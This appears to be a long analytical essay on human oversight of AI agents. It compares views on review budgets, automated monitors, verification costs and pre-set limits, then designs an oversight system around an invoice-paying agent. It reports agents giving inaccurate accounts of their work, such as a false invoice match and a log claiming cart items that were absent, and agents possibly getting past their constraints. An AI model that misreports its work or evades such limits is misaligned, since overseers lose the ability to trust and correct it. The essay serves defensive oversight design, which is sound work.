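The budget thesis, the claim that weak oversight is a political and budgetary choice, has several rivals. Their supporters mostly accept that institutions skimp on review, but doubt that more reviewers and slower agents would solve the problem. Some think people don't have enough attention to check everything agents do, so machines must do most of the checking. Others think review comes too late, and that people should focus on deciding what an agent may do and whether to use it at all. A more pointed criticism is that a rule requiring a human overseer can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable.

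### Attention as a hard limit

Paying for a second reviewer doesn't make either reviewer read faster. At 240 words a minute, Magentic-One's 7,230-word log on presidents' birthplaces takes half an hour to read. Two people who split the log would finish in fifteen minutes, but if an assumption in the first half contradicted a result in the second, neither of them would see both. The same problem arises with harmful patterns, such as the secretary agent's refusals to students, because somebody has to see the whole pattern or trust a summary of it. An employer also can't hire someone who is as alert at the three-hundredth approval as at the first, though it can pay for shorter shifts.

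Emre Kazim, co-founder of the company Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that independent AI systems should monitor other AI systems, under rules and thresholds that people set. He points out that a single fraud-detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, and that the record of an agent's workflow can be too dense for anyone to interpret. In flash crashes and runaway advertising spending, he writes, people were often in the loop, but the failure spread before they noticed. Under his proposal, the systems would log every action in a form that people could inspect and reverse. People would design these arrangements, handle the serious cases that the monitor passes to them, and answer for the results.

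Kazim has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company sells AI governance software and his article urges technology leaders to invest in such tools. The systems in his examples also differ from many agents. A fraud model makes the same kind of decision millions of times, so a monitor can compare its error rate from hour to hour. A coding agent might make fifty different kinds of changes in a day, and a person could read most of them.

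Supporters of the budget thesis can accept everything here about reading and vigilance and still ask who decided that the agent should produce so much. They can also point out that Kazim's remedy needs reviewers. If a company handled a million transactions an hour and a monitor sent one in a thousand to reviewers, who took eight minutes on each, the company would need about 134 reviewers at work at any time. Automated checking may well be the only way to reduce a million cases to a thousand, but people must still review the thousand. The monitor must also select the right cases, and researchers can measure whether it does.

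### An economic model of scarce verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, develop the scarcity argument into a formal model. They argue that once agents can carry out tasks cheaply, growth depends on people's capacity to verify the results. By verification they mean checking outcomes, auditing conduct and taking responsibility for what the agent did. They arrange tasks from the easiest to the hardest to automate and give each task two costs:

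- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ automation scale
- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The automation scale combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The feedback delay is the time before an error becomes apparent, and experience is the amount human reviewers have built up.

A firm gives a task to an agent when the cost to automate is below the wage a person would earn for it. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. Tasks that pass both tests fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the safe industrial zone. Tasks that agents can do cheaply but that are too expensive for people to check fall in the runaway risk zone. As computing power grows, the cost to automate falls towards zero, so agents eventually take on every task. More computing power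 does not by itself lower the cost to verify, so the risk zone grows.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the wage is 60, experience is 10 and the budget is 30. The firm can check any task whose errors appear within five days. If a wrong payment brings a complaint after three days, checking the payment costs 18, within the budget. If a flaw in a contract takes 200 days to appear, checking the contract would cost 1,200, so the firm lets it through unchecked.

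For Catalini and colleagues, the cost of reviewing a contract depends on how long its outcome takes to appear, not on how long the contract takes to read. They reason that an expert who approves a long-term decision remains responsible until the outcome is known, and charges for that risk even if the reading took an hour. The scarce resource in their account is therefore experienced people willing to answer for results, while Kazim's concern is the speed of human review.

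The model's other main assumption is that people gain experience through routine work and deliberate practice, and lose it at a steady rate. Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, and agents then reduce the routine share to a tenth. People's experience eventually falls to a third of its former level, and each check costs three times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop, because juniors no longer do the work that would have trained them as reviewers. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections become training data that helps agents take over more of the experts' work.

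The evidence cited for the missing junior loop is a 2025 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to others. This fits the model's first step, in which firms need fewer juniors. It doesn't show that the next generation of reviewers will be less competent, which would take years to observe.

The model supports the budget thesis more than its gloomy language suggests. Catalini and colleagues prove that raising the verification budget can widen the range of tasks people can check and never narrows it. In the example, doubling the budget to 60 extends the range from five days to ten, enough to offset a halving of experience. They also propose simulated practice to rebuild experience, tools that expose errors sooner, and liability and insurance rules that would give firms a reason to raise their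 budgets. But they warn that the best experts' wages may rise faster than their efficiency, which would make each check by a better reviewer cost more.

Catalini and colleagues do describe one hard limit, which they call the structural blind spot. It covers tasks that nobody can verify at any budget, typically because feedback takes very long or the situation is deeply uncertain. This is a separate judgement about the world, since under their cost formula a large enough budget covers any finite delay. It is plausible for a twenty-year investment plan, but they do not estimate how much of agents' work is like that. Some of the scarcity of human verification also comes from their definitions. They count any check that software can perform, such as running a test on code, as execution, so human verification includes only what nobody has yet automated.

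Catalini and colleagues also give a rule for how much work to hand to agents. They calculate harmful output by multiplying the amount of agents' work by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree to which the agents depart from what people intended. If nobody verifies 20 per cent of the work, and a tenth of that goes against people's intentions, a hundred units of work produce two harmful units. A firm that tolerates only two harmful units must stop at a hundred units of work. If the unverified share rises to 40 per cent, it must cut the work to fifty units. This is close to Zechner's advice to cap an agent's code at what people can review, but the rule allows some unreviewed output.

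Catalini and colleagues disagree with Kazim about automated checking. Machine checks become cheaper as computing power grows, so a firm can report that it has verified more and more of its agents' work. But if the checker and the agent share blind spots, the checker will miss the same errors, and the firm's confidence will be unjustified. Kazim's monitor is independent of the system it watches, but that answers the objection only if the two tend to make different mistakes, which buying them from different vendors doesn't guarantee. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots greatly worsen agents' drift from human intentions, but do not measure the effect. They make an exception for work that is much easier to check than to produce, such as a mathematical proof.

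### Control before the agent acts

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues against relying on a last-minute human override as the main safeguard in combat. He says overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because people then have little time and poor information.

Santoro gives the example of a patrol that has heard of a threat involving a white van and then sees one. The soldiers would look at how it moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. Defenders of human control often say that nobody can turn such judgement into rules. Santoro replies that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue, Santoro argues, the override is a poor basis for a life-and-death decision.

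Any targeting system has to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of attacking a harmless vehicle. Santoro thinks leaders should set that balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under pressure will not set it consistently. Operators would still watch the system and step in if, for instance, its pattern of attacks drifted from what commanders expected, but they would no longer be the main check on each decision. He considers this compatible with the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify where people must exercise it.

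One objection is that combat is too varied for any model to learn from past data. Santoro answers that if a model trained on extensive data can't handle a situation, there is little reason to expect a hurried operator to do better. But an operator who doesn't understand a situation can hold fire, whereas a system will do so only if its designers have given it a way to detect situations it can't handle, which is hard when they did not foresee them.

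Another objection is that nobody will be responsible for a strike if no one approves it. Santoro would extend responsibility to the engineers, procurement officers and leaders involved, using the distinctions that military law already draws between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. The captain of the John S. McCain was charged with homicide after a collision to which the ship's design contributed, which suggests that practice is far from what Santoro proposes.

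Santoro limits his argument in two ways that matter for civilian AI agents. He accepts that human oversight can work as a backstop in areas such as traffic management and service delivery, where people can see errors, revisit decisions and tolerate delay. Much office work is like this, so his reasoning applies better to wiping a database than to paying an ordinary invoice. He also has in mind an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", but a reviewer often has more.

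*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false alarm around 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. This human check came late and under extreme pressure, but it worked because people had independent evidence to consult. The clerk who phones a supplier on the number already on file also has independent evidence, and her employer can pay for the time the call takes.

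Mitchell, Ghosh and their colleagues use the case to argue against giving up human control. They rank systems by how much the model decides. In the simplest, software displays the model's output. At the next level, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. Above that, it selects tools and their inputs, and higher still, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. In a fully autonomous agent, the model writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers decide what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security breach they did not foresee.

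Mitchell, Ghosh and their colleagues conclude that nobody should develop agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Some people support full autonomy because they expect it to compensate for human error, or because they expect general AI to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The researchers reply that people should keep some control over such AI even if it is worth building. They find that greater autonomy increases risks to safety, security and privacy, and brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and assistance. Their analysis of research, marketing material, industry surveys and news reports gives good reasons to expect more harm from more autonomy, but it doesn't measure how much more.

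The line is also less clear than the ranking suggests, because coding agents now routinely write and run new code. An agent confined to a test copy of a database may be working within predefined constraints, but one with the password to the live database may be able to get past them. In practice, the proposal depends more on whether an agent can get past its constraints than on whether it can write code.

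The budget thesis applies to limits too, because somebody has to test an agent before it goes into use, decide what it may do, and revise those limits when they prove wrong. An institution that won't pay for reviewers may not pay for this work either, and pressure for speed affects the decision to deploy as much as the review that follows. Limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that cannot delete anything cannot clean up old records, so a busy manager may eventually give it permission. And because limits cannot easily enforce priorities, people still have to exercise some judgement afterwards. Limits are still the better safeguard against a sudden, irreversible loss, because they don't depend on anyone noticing in time.

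### How a required overseer can legitimise a bad system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them. The agency and its supplier can then avoid accountability by pointing to the human overseer. Elish's moral crumple zone describes who takes the blame after an accident, while Green's concern starts with the decision to buy the system, which an official might have refused without the reassurance of a human overseer.

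Suppose a city wants an agent to handle applications for housing support by reading the documents, requesting missing papers and recommending whom to refuse. Some residents object that refusals depend on judgements about hardship that an agent cannot make. Under a rule that requires human review, the city can answer that a caseworker will confirm every refusal. That answer doesn't address whether an agent should make such recommendations at all, which was the residents' objection. If the caseworkers then approve nearly all of them, the residents have a worse system than before and will find it harder to argue against.

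Green does not think better training and better design would fully fix human oversight. He proposes relying mainly on "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and present empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public must then be able to review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if it wins approval.

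In the housing example, the city would first have to defend using an agent for these decisions. It might then give caseworkers a hundred files with known errors, at the caseload they would have in practice. If they caught only thirty, the city could not present their review as an adequate safeguard. When nobody knows whether oversight works, the city has to wait under Green's proposal, whereas a simple requirement for a human reviewer would let it appoint one and go ahead.

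Green's diagnosis overlaps with the budget thesis. He told the *Financial Times* that the people who oversee automated decisions, such as bans on Gmail accounts, have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and that people may also be bad at making or evaluating such decisions (summarised by the University of Michigan's Ford School in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). More staff would ease the schedule, but would help much less if people are bad at the judgement itself.

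Supporters of the budget thesis can reply that reviewers have often failed in poor conditions, which is weak evidence about reviewers with time, training and authority. But they have no reason to oppose Green's test, since a well-staffed agency could use it to prove them right. A better objection is that rejecting a system also has drawbacks. If the city rejects the agent, its caseworkers may still have a six-month backlog and make errors of their own, so a fair assessment would compare the agent with the service people get now.

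Green wrote about government algorithms, and his proposal is harder to apply to AI agents. A scoring tool can stay the same for years, but a supplier may replace an agent's underlying model within months, and evidence gathered on the old model may not hold for the new one. Agencies would have to repeat their tests, and the public could hardly vote on every update. A private company also has no obvious public to ask for approval, though a regulator or a works council could partly fill that role. The requirement for evidence is easier to apply to companies. Any company that claims its reviewers make an agent safe can be asked to show that those reviewers catch the agent's errors.

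### Where the accounts part

To help the clerk who had to approve three hundred payments a day, a supporter of the budget thesis would hire four more clerks or send her fewer requests. Kazim would have another system check all the payments and send her only the serious cases. Catalini and colleagues would ask whether that system misses the same frauds as the agent, and who will train the clerk's successor. Someone who prefers to restrict the agent would first limit its access to the bank. Green would ask why the company counts her approval as a safeguard when nobody has tested whether she catches false invoices.

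The company could do all of these things, and the second invoice company did several. The accounts disagree about which measure to rely on when money is short and how much the others can achieve. Some of their supporters haven't written directly about budgets or speed, so some entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Account | What more money would buy | What slower agents would buy | What finding would refute it |
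|---|---|---|---|
| Budget thesis | Enough trained reviewers with time and authority to catch most serious errors | Time for review before actions take effect | Well-supported reviewers miss nearly as many errors as hurried ones |
| Attention as a hard limit (Kazim) | Better automated monitors; more human reviewers would add little | Little, unless the agents became too slow to be useful | People oversee busy, useful agents well while doing most of the checking themselves |
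| Scarce verification (Catalini and colleagues) | A wider range of tasks that people can check, outside the structural blind spot | Less unverified output | People's capacity to verify keeps pace as agents take over routine work |
| Control before the agent acts (Santoro; Mitchell, Ghosh and their colleagues) | Better design, testing and barriers | Some help for late review, mainly where reviewers have independent evidence | Late review prevents more serious harm than limits set in advance, even when time is short |
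| Required overseers legitimise bad systems (Green) | Evidence on whether oversight works, and some improvement in it | Less hurried overseers, but no justification for an unsuitable system | Required overseers reliably correct faulty algorithms, and agencies with such rules adopt no more bad systems than others |

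## The parts of a system for reviewing agents' actions

The budget thesis holds only if engineers can build a review system that suits agents. They can build one for an agent that pays invoices, mostly from existing parts. The least reliable part is the explanation a reviewer gets of how the agent reached its proposal. This weakness is more serious for agents whose work varies more than paying invoices.

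The parts depend on one another, so this section follows a single action through all of them. The company whose clerk reviews about fifteen invoices a day ordered 1,800 catalogues from a printing firm at €2.70 each, or €4,860 in all. The firm emails an invoice for the same total, but it charges €4,050 for 1,500 catalogues plus a rush fee of €810. The invoice also gives a new bank account. The delivery note lists 1,500 catalogues too. The agent compares only the totals, reports a match and proposes to pay.

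### Identity and permissions

The agent needs its own account. If it logs in as the clerk, the bank's records won't show which payments were hers and which were the agent's, and nobody can cut off the agent without also cutting off the clerk. A separate account also makes narrow permissions possible. This agent may read one mailbox, look up orders and delivery notes, and place a payment in a queue, but it cannot release money or change a supplier's bank details.

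Microsoft offers an agent for similar work, the Payables Agent, in its accounting software Business Central. The agent monitors a designated mailbox, and only users with a particular setting or system permission can configure it. This restriction matters because anyone who can widen an agent's permissions can undo the other safeguards.

Permissions are dependable only if software outside the model enforces them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a way to do this for a whole application. Developers write a specification that lists the agents, what each agent may do, the tools, the data sources and the points where a person must decide. Software between the agents and their tools produces records for auditors and checks requests against the specification, so the limits hold "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint".

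The form of a request affects how well software can check it. In their critical review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) favour typed calls, which name an operation and its arguments. A typed call to pay a supplier €4,860 has fields for the supplier, amount and account, which a program can compare with the order. If the agent makes the same payment by clicking through a bank's website, the program has to work out from the clicks what the agent is doing.

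A company can have a good reason for each permission it grants an agent and still overlook what the permissions allow in combination. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on Futurium about the AI Act's oversight article, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless, but a sequence of calls can take data out of the company and erase the original. The post concludes that oversight has to examine actions as they happen.

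Remy Wehrung, a commenter, objects that the company should first justify granting those permissions together. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, replies that outsiders cannot check such a justification without evidence of what the agent did. Both points hold for an agent that needs all three permissions. But an invoice agent doesn't need to delete anything, and removing a permission is cheaper than monitoring how the agent uses it.

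### Triage

Permissions stop only the failures that somebody foresaw, so Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, want companies to monitor agents as well as restrict them. People can't review every action, so the agent's proposal goes next to triage, which sorts actions by risk and sends only some to a human reviewer. *Article 14 at runtime* calls for each consequential action to be permitted, sent to a person, or refused, with the reason recorded.

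The company sorts payments by how much is at stake, whether anyone could reverse them, and how far they depart from earlier cases. The printer's €4,860 invoice is under the monthly cap, and the clerk can withdraw the payment until five o'clock. But the company has never paid into this bank account, so the invoice goes to her for review.

Novelty is the hardest of these to score because the software has few similar cases for comparison. *Article 14 at runtime* therefore recommends giving each risk score a range. Suppose the company sends the clerk any payment whose risk might exceed 0.5. An invoice with a score of 0.4 and a range of 0.35 to 0.45 goes through without review, but one with the same score and a range of 0.15 to 0.85 goes to the clerk.

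One way to calculate the range is conformal prediction, which uses the size of past errors to set a width that contains the true value in a chosen share of cases, provided new cases resemble old ones. A new kind of fraud may not resemble them, so the post also recommends updating the calculation as results come in, although this helps only after somebody has discovered the fraud. A fixed rule that refers every new bank account for review doesn't need an estimate.

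Triage also limits the cost of monitoring. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, companies now choose what to monitor by engineering budget rather than by risk. They would monitor an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings. They cite Anthropic's method of screening its models' outputs for policy violations, which runs a check that needs little computing on every output and a more intensive check only on the outputs that the first one flags. This cut the extra computing from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent.

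They also recommend sampling, as network engineers do when they log one data packet in a thousand. This works less well for payments, because a fraud may consist of a single invoice, which a one-in-a-thousand sample would almost certainly miss. Sampling is better suited to finding patterns, such as small firms waiting longest to be paid.

When triage wrongly clears a payment, no reviewer sees it, so the mistake may go unnoticed for months. Mistakes are more likely if the software relies on the agent's own report. Here the agent reported a match, and only a program that compared the order and the invoice directly would have found the difference. The software also needs the record of past actions, because ten payments of €900 to the same new account may need review even if no single payment does.

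### Staging

Staging means either holding an action in a form that people can inspect before it takes effect, or saving what they would need to undo it. Without staging, the money may be gone before the clerk reviews the payment, which leaves little to decide. Microsoft says its agent extracts the data from an emailed invoice, matches the vendor, suggests how to enter each line in the accounts, and creates a draft purchase invoice for a person to approve. In our example, even approved payments wait for the five o'clock batch.

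Some software can return an agent to an earlier point. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) built AGDebugger, which saves the state of a team of agents before each message. A developer can go back, edit a message and run the work again from there. With such a tool, an engineer could return the invoice agent to where it compared the totals and tell it to compare the lines.

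Resetting an agent does not undo a payment it has made or an email it has sent. A company can ask for its money back, but the recipient may refuse or have disappeared. Reviewers therefore need to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them, whereas an invoice filed under the wrong heading can usually be corrected later.

Staging fails when the action that takes effect differs from the one the reviewer saw. The clerk's approval should apply to one supplier, one amount and one account, and lapse if any of them changes. Other software must also not treat the draft as an approved payment. If the accounting system marks the invoice as paid too early, the printer may receive a confirmation before the clerk has opened the file.

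### The approval gate

At an approval gate, the agent waits for a person's permission. Luo and Leon-Garcia's definition also includes waiting for a clarification or other input. This broader definition suits the printer's invoice, because the clerk may need to find out whether anyone agreed to a rush fee.

The approval gate needs triage to limit the number of requests, staging so that actions can wait safely, and a rule for unanswered requests. If the clerk reviewing an invoice is ill, the invoice should stay unpaid and pass to a colleague. A gate that opens after an hour without an answer would approve actions that reviewers were too busy to read. How long actions can wait depends on how many reviewers there are.

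Even a gate that reliably holds the payment may not get the clerk to think about it. Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to encourage thought, which they call strategic friction:

- Pre-commitment: reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record for auditors.
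- Delay and choice: reviewers decide whether and when to look at the agent's output.
- Reasoning probes: at high-stakes moments, the software asks a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- Action gating: the agent cannot take a consequential step until a person explicitly verifies it, and the software may offer alternatives to choose from.

With pre-commitment, the clerk would see the order, the delivery note and the invoice, and enter what she thinks the company owes before seeing the agent's figure. The difference between her €4,050 and the agent's €4,860 would lead her to the rush fee. If she saw €4,860 beside a green tick first, she might compare the totals, as the agent did, and agree. Pre-commitment takes longer than pressing a button, so it makes sense only for the invoices that triage refers to her. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may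 dislike systems that discourage overreliance.

### The reviewer's screen

The evidence on the clerk's screen should come from the original documents and systems, not from the agent's description of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent can operate a web browser. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

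Reviewers also need to know what the agent did not look at. In another task, the agent had to find every appetizer with tuna on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, it never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the heading was visible. A list of the agent's actions has no entry for a page it did not read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues regard showing such omissions to reviewers as an open design problem, along with showing searches that find nothing and small choices that turn out to change the result. A note that the agent had found no agreement to a rush fee would help the clerk more than a list of successful lookups.

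In a further study, they compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, because steps that looked reasonable encouraged them to trust a wrong answer. They did best with a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A later interface that built on this display made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate. The clerk's screen could use such a display to show that the agent had assumed the order and invoice matched because their totals did.

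The clerk also needs other options, because neither approving nor refusing €4,860 is quite right. She might pay the €4,050 that the company clearly owes, hold the whole invoice, or query the fee. The company's rules should set these options, because the agent could leave out the best one if it wrote the list alone.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that, for groups of related actions, the agent complete a logical unit of work and present it as a set of changes, which programmers call a diff. Suppose the agent proposes updates to forty supplier records, which might run to forty pages if printed in full. A diff shows only the old and new values of the fields that would change, so a new bank account stands out among corrected postcodes. The clerk reviewing the updates must be able to reject one and accept the rest, or she may let a bad one through to avoid losing thirty-nine good ones.

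Passi and Singh call the general aim "actionable transparency", which means showing people the cues that reveal a failure while they can still intervene, instead of showing them everything. One biologist they observed had such a cue for an agent that classified the leg movements of fruit flies. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. Any other pattern meant that something had already gone wrong.

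The plot could look right even if the labels were wrong. Some programming languages number a list from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused the two conventions could attach every label to the wrong video frame. Similarly, a chart of the printer's past invoices would reveal a bill ten times the usual size, but not a plausible rush fee.

### A usable record

Software can log everything an agent does, but a complete log is not a usable record. Epperson and colleagues tested Magentic-One with a question about presidents' birthplaces, which they chose because its agents consistently got it wrong. To learn why the agents had not given the correct answer, Braintree and Honolulu, a developer would have to search all 90 messages and 7,230 words of the log. The agents also got a question about a baseball player's statistics wrong, and that log was 6,368 words long. Developers told the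 researchers that they usually saved all the messages to a single text file and read it afterwards.

The fruit-fly case is the reverse, because the number was right but the method, which used one fly for the whole group, was wrong. A record with one row per fly would probably have made the fault obvious, because rows would have been missing or identical.

A usable record should therefore let a reviewer trace a result back to the steps behind it, and its structure should follow the method the task requires. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see how the agent produced it. Paying an invoice has a well-known method: match each line to the order, check the quantities against the delivery note, and compare the bank account with the one on file. The record should have an entry for each step, with the documents the agent used. This agent compared only totals, so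 the entry for matching lines would be blank, and the clerk could see that without reading a log.

The full log is still useful to investigators. The agent's own explanation cannot replace it because, as Passi and Singh point out, such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's summaries against the raw log for discrepancies.

A record also needs protection against later changes. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends a chain of entries, each linking an action to the agent's identity, the decision about that action and the evidence for the decision. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. But someone who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate every code, so the company should also leave a copy of the latest code with an outsider, such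 as its auditor. The chain can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true when it was written.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything is impractical. In their example, a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients would have to store and process every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents. They want companies to capture meaningful logs at the right level of detail. An invoice company could reasonably log every action and the evidence for it without keeping all the text the model produces along the way. Logging less risks discarding something an investigator later needs, so riskier agents need fuller logs.

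In our example, the supplier of the model, the maker of the accounting software and the bank may each hold part of the history of one payment. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that would list which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, so that monitoring would work the same way across the industry. They want privacy built in from the start, with rules on what to log, who can see it and how long to keep it. Invoices contain names and bank details, which careless logging would duplicate.

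Existing standards do not fill this gap. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent standardise how agents exchange requests with tools and other agents. Zhu and Cai find that these protocols help systems work together but do not make it safe to delegate work to those systems. Organisations can secure their own access to logs before a common format exists. Passi and Singh advise them to adopt an agent only if the vendor grants access to the logs relevant to an incident and allows an independent assessment.

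### A second reviewer

The clerk calls the printer on the number already on file. The printer confirms the new account but insists on the rush fee. She can approve €4,050, but company policy requires her to pass the disputed fee to someone with more authority.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a second check for consequential actions and propose two rules for choosing reviewers. Role assignment requires reviewers to have the expertise to judge the work, and role separation excludes anyone who benefits from approval. For instance, the manager who ordered the catalogues should not decide about the fee, because he may have agreed to it by phone and forgotten to tell anyone.

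Expertise matters most when the reviewer has to use judgement. Srikumar and Nguyen note that when software flags a possible compliance violation in a bank's handling of a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. Someone trained only to sort alerts could not make that judgement.

A second check adds little if each reviewer relies on the other. A finance manager who sees the clerk's verdict before examining the case is in the same position as the clerk would have been if she had been shown the green tick. Like her, he could record his own view first. The company also has to name a second reviewer who is available that day, and the record has to be clear enough for that person to use without the clerk's help.

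### The stop mechanism

If three suppliers report wrong payments within an hour, the clerk has to deal with the agent, not just one invoice. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to run a task again. At the invoice company, a halt would stop the agent from taking new steps. Revoking its credentials would make the bank refuse its requests, and cancelling the batch would hold back payments the clerk had already approved.

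The clerk should be able to do all three without asking anyone. A needless stop delays some payments by a day, but waiting for a manager's permission could let several more frauds through. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so it can require the manager's approval and a written reason.

The stop mechanism depends on most of the other parts. Because the agent has a separate identity, the clerk can cut it off without stopping the payroll. The record shows her which payments are unfinished, and staging gives her a safe place to leave them.

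A company can stop its own agents but not other people's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find that who governs the agents determines which controls are available and who can use them. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. If the printer has an agent that sends invoices and chases payment, the clerk cannot switch it off. On a shared platform, the rules could oblige the printer to stop it when she asks. On the open internet, she could only block its messages.

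### Testing the reviewers

If a clerk approves every invoice, the agent may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading. The company can help find out which by placing a known mistake, called a seeded error, among the real cases. It could send her a copy of the printer's invoice under another supplier's name and see whether she notices the fee. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one be given a break, a different task or retraining. Staging is essential here, because the false payment must not go out even if she approves it.

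Canaries can test the agent too. Someone can delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent reports that the file is missing.

Audits review past decisions on real invoices. They should include payments that triage cleared without human review, because errors seeded in the clerk's queue cannot reveal mistakes in payments that never reach her. Complaints also help find mistakes, since a supplier will often notice an underpayment before an auditor does. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent can affect people who have no part in running it, and that these people need their own ways to learn of its actions, challenge them and obtain a remedy.

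Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring how reviewers work. The software could track whether:

- review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise for more complex cases;
- reviewers disagree with the agent less as time passes;
- reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise;
- the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire.

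The last two measures are new proposals, while the others draw on earlier research. None is conclusive alone. For example, the clerk may disagree with the agent less often because she is tired or because the agent has improved, and seeded errors can help distinguish the two.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, a clerk can leave an invoice open without reading it if her manager wants longer reviews, or refuse a few harmless invoices if he wants more disagreement.

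They leave open how best to manage these risks. A company could report results only by team and forbid managers to use them in decisions about pay. But a clerk who misses a canary can be given a break or retraining only if somebody knows that she missed it. The software could notify her of a miss privately, and inform her manager only after several misses.

Other measures in their inventory require less watching. Reviewers can take enforced breaks, share long or high-stakes work across shifts, and rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The clerk might process one morning's invoices each week without the agent, which would also preserve the skill she needs to judge its work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, breaks, rotation, role separation, canaries and audits still work when a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they do not depend on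 her noticing the decline.

### What agent software supplies in 2026

Existing software is strongest on permissions, drafts and approval gates. Magentic-UI lets users edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser, and approve irreversible actions. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe Nvidia's OpenShell as restricting an agent's access to files, credentials and networks. They have also built a prototype of selected parts of their own design. Sirkkavaara presents Vaara, an open-source tool, as a source of evidence about what agents do while they run. Organisations still have to make most of the arrangements for second reviews and for testing reviewers themselves.

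| Part | What existing software supplies | What is still a proposal or a task for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Configuration rights in the Payables Agent; access limits in OpenShell | A portable specification for a whole application, so far a prototype |
| Triage | Approval rules for consequential actions | Monitoring matched to risk, which Srikumar and Nguyen find most companies have not built |
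| Staging | Draft invoices; saved states in AGDebugger | Dependable recovery after actions in live systems |
| Approval gate | Approval before irreversible actions in Magentic-UI | Pre-commitment and reasoning probes as standard features |
| Reviewer's screen | Plans, lists of actions, screenshots and summaries | Displays of assumptions, so far a prototype; ways to show what the agent missed |
| Record | Logs; tamper-evident chains in Vaara | A shared format with privacy rules |
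| Second reviewer | Review of drafts by the Payables Agent's supervisors | Rules on expertise, independence and escalation |
| Stop mechanism | Browser takeover in Magentic-UI | Named people with authority; stops that work across organisations |
| Tests of reviewers | Logs that auditors can use | Seeded errors, rotation and measures of reviewers' attention |

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* states that the agent shows its drafts to "agent supervisors", so a real product already gives some people this role. The product cannot give them time to read the drafts, and a well-designed interface does not ensure that people will want the job. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports that its interface was easy to use in a test with twelve users, but only 41.7 per cent of them agreed that they would like to use the system frequently. One did not want to use such agents at all because they would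 lose control.

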